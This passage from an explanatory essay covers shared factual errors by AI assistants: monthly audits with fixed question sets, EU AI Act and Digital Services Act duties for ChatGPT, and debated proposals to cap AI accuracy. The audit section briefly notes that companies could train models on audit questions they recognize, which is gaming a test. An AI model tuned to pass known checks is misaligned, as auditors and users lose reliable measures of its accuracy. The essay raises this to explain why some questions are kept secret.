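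Auditors could look for errors to correct by asking each assistant the same questions every month, several times each and in several languages, and saving the answers and the pages they cite. These records would show when an error first appears, whether other assistants later also make it, and whether it returns after a model update. Auditors would need to repeat each question because a model's answers often vary by chance, as they did on Romanian history.

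Using the same questions each month also makes small changes easier to detect. If an audit used 1,000 new questions each time, a rise in errors from 5% to 7% would be barely distinguishable from chance, partly because one set of questions might be harder than the other. A fixed set removes that difference in difficulty, but companies could train their models on questions they recognize, so the auditors would have to keep some secret.

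Robbins proposes that senior practitioners in fields such as medicine and law audit models' outputs over long periods, with the authority to turn the failures they find into new standards and training material. They are more likely to notice when an answer leaves out something important, which a test with fixed answers can miss. But their time is expensive, and they may share the blind spots of their profession.

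### What European law requires

The most relevant European Union laws are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services such as social networks and search engines.

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, companies must tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until December 2 to start marking their output. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

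Neither duty makes an answer more likely to be true. Most users probably already know that ChatGPT is an AI, and its warning that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect in the experiments by Spearing and colleagues. Marking could do more about errors that return through training or web search, because a company could use the marks to filter out AI-written pages. This would not remove pages where people repeat an assistant's mistake in their own words.

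The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as employment, education and law enforcement. Lawmakers postponed those rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Goodwin notes that the EU's AI Office now supervises systems built on general-purpose models, instead of national regulators. One regulator can therefore compare complaints from different countries about the same assistant.

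The Digital Services Act addresses the problem more directly. On August 31, 2026, the EU classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. It will have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including those to elections, public security, fundamental rights and users' health.

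A wrong polling date or dangerous medical advice could fall under these risks, but the wrong year for a flood probably wouldn't. The law requires OpenAI to look for certain harms, act on them and submit to independent audits, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. The August announcement named no other assistant, so it doesn't place these duties on Claude or the Gemini app.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) argues that they cover the part that retrieves web pages but not the chat function. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI also has to assess. They put the number of ChatGPT search users in the EU at 159.1 million and point out that many conversations involve no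 search. If Stan is right, OpenAI may not have to assess a false date that comes from the model's training.

The law's rules on data may be its most useful part for studying shared errors. From January, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to investigate systemic risks. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that AlgorithmWatch is already using such access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could use the same rules to find out how often different people receive the same wrong answer, if they can tie the request to a listed risk such as harm to elections or media diversity.

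### Should governments limit how accurate an AI can be?

In the knowledge-collapse model, good advice from an AI removes people's reason to study. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest "garbling", deliberately making an AI's personal recommendations less precise so that studying stays worthwhile. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes two stages. Governments would first suspend AI systems that give tailored advice, until people had rebuilt enough general knowledge to escape the collapse. They would then allow the systems back with a permanent cap on accuracy.

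In the model, sharing general knowledge always makes people better off, and only personal advice does harm. The proposed cap would apply to advice about which bonds a particular investor should buy. It wouldn't limit explanations of how bonds work or require wrong answers about history. But an assistant often mixes general knowledge and personal advice in one reply, and a regulator would have to tell them apart.

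A cap could also create shared errors, depending on how a company met it. If the limit were 80% and the assistant gave everyone the same bad advice in one case out of five, all its users would make the same mistakes. Giving bad advice in different cases to different people would scatter the mistakes, but some people would still lose money or take the wrong medicine because the law required bad advice. Vaguer advice would be less harmful than false advice. The assistant could tell the investor to keep between 40% and 80% of her savings in bonds and let her choose the exact share.

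Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the case for a cap depends on an unmeasured assumption about how sharply people cut back on studying as AI improves. Licences, reputations and legal liability may keep doctors and engineers studying however good the AI becomes. If most people respond the same way, a cap would make advice worse and protect very little.

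The evidence is hard to interpret. Questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi point out that some of the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it. AI also adds to general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. In Kallel and El Louadi's extended sketch of the model, general knowledge can grow as AI improves, if AI contributes more than people stop contributing.

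A cap would also be hard to enforce. No company wants to make its own product worse, and a country that leads in AI has little reason to accept a limit. An inspector couldn't measure accuracy with a single number, because a model may be excellent on tax law and poor on drug interactions. Kallel and El Louadi think rules for single professions are more realistic, because some professions already restrict how people give advice. Robbins objects to the idea of a cap and would rather pay experienced people to maintain knowledge than weaken the tools.

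These objections make a general cap hard to justify on present evidence. The economists and their critics agree much more on the alternative of making it easier for people to pool what they know through forums, professional networks and open repositories. In the economists' model, better pooling always makes people better off. It should also help with shared errors, because a page written from first-hand experience can contradict an assistant's mistake.

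Assistants could contribute to this. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of a programmer who fixes a problem and uses an assistant to document the fix for others to reuse. The programmer has tested the fix, so the documentation contains knowledge that didn't come from the model alone. But if the assistant also adds background that nobody checks, the documentation may repeat one of the assistant's errors and look like independent confirmation of that error.
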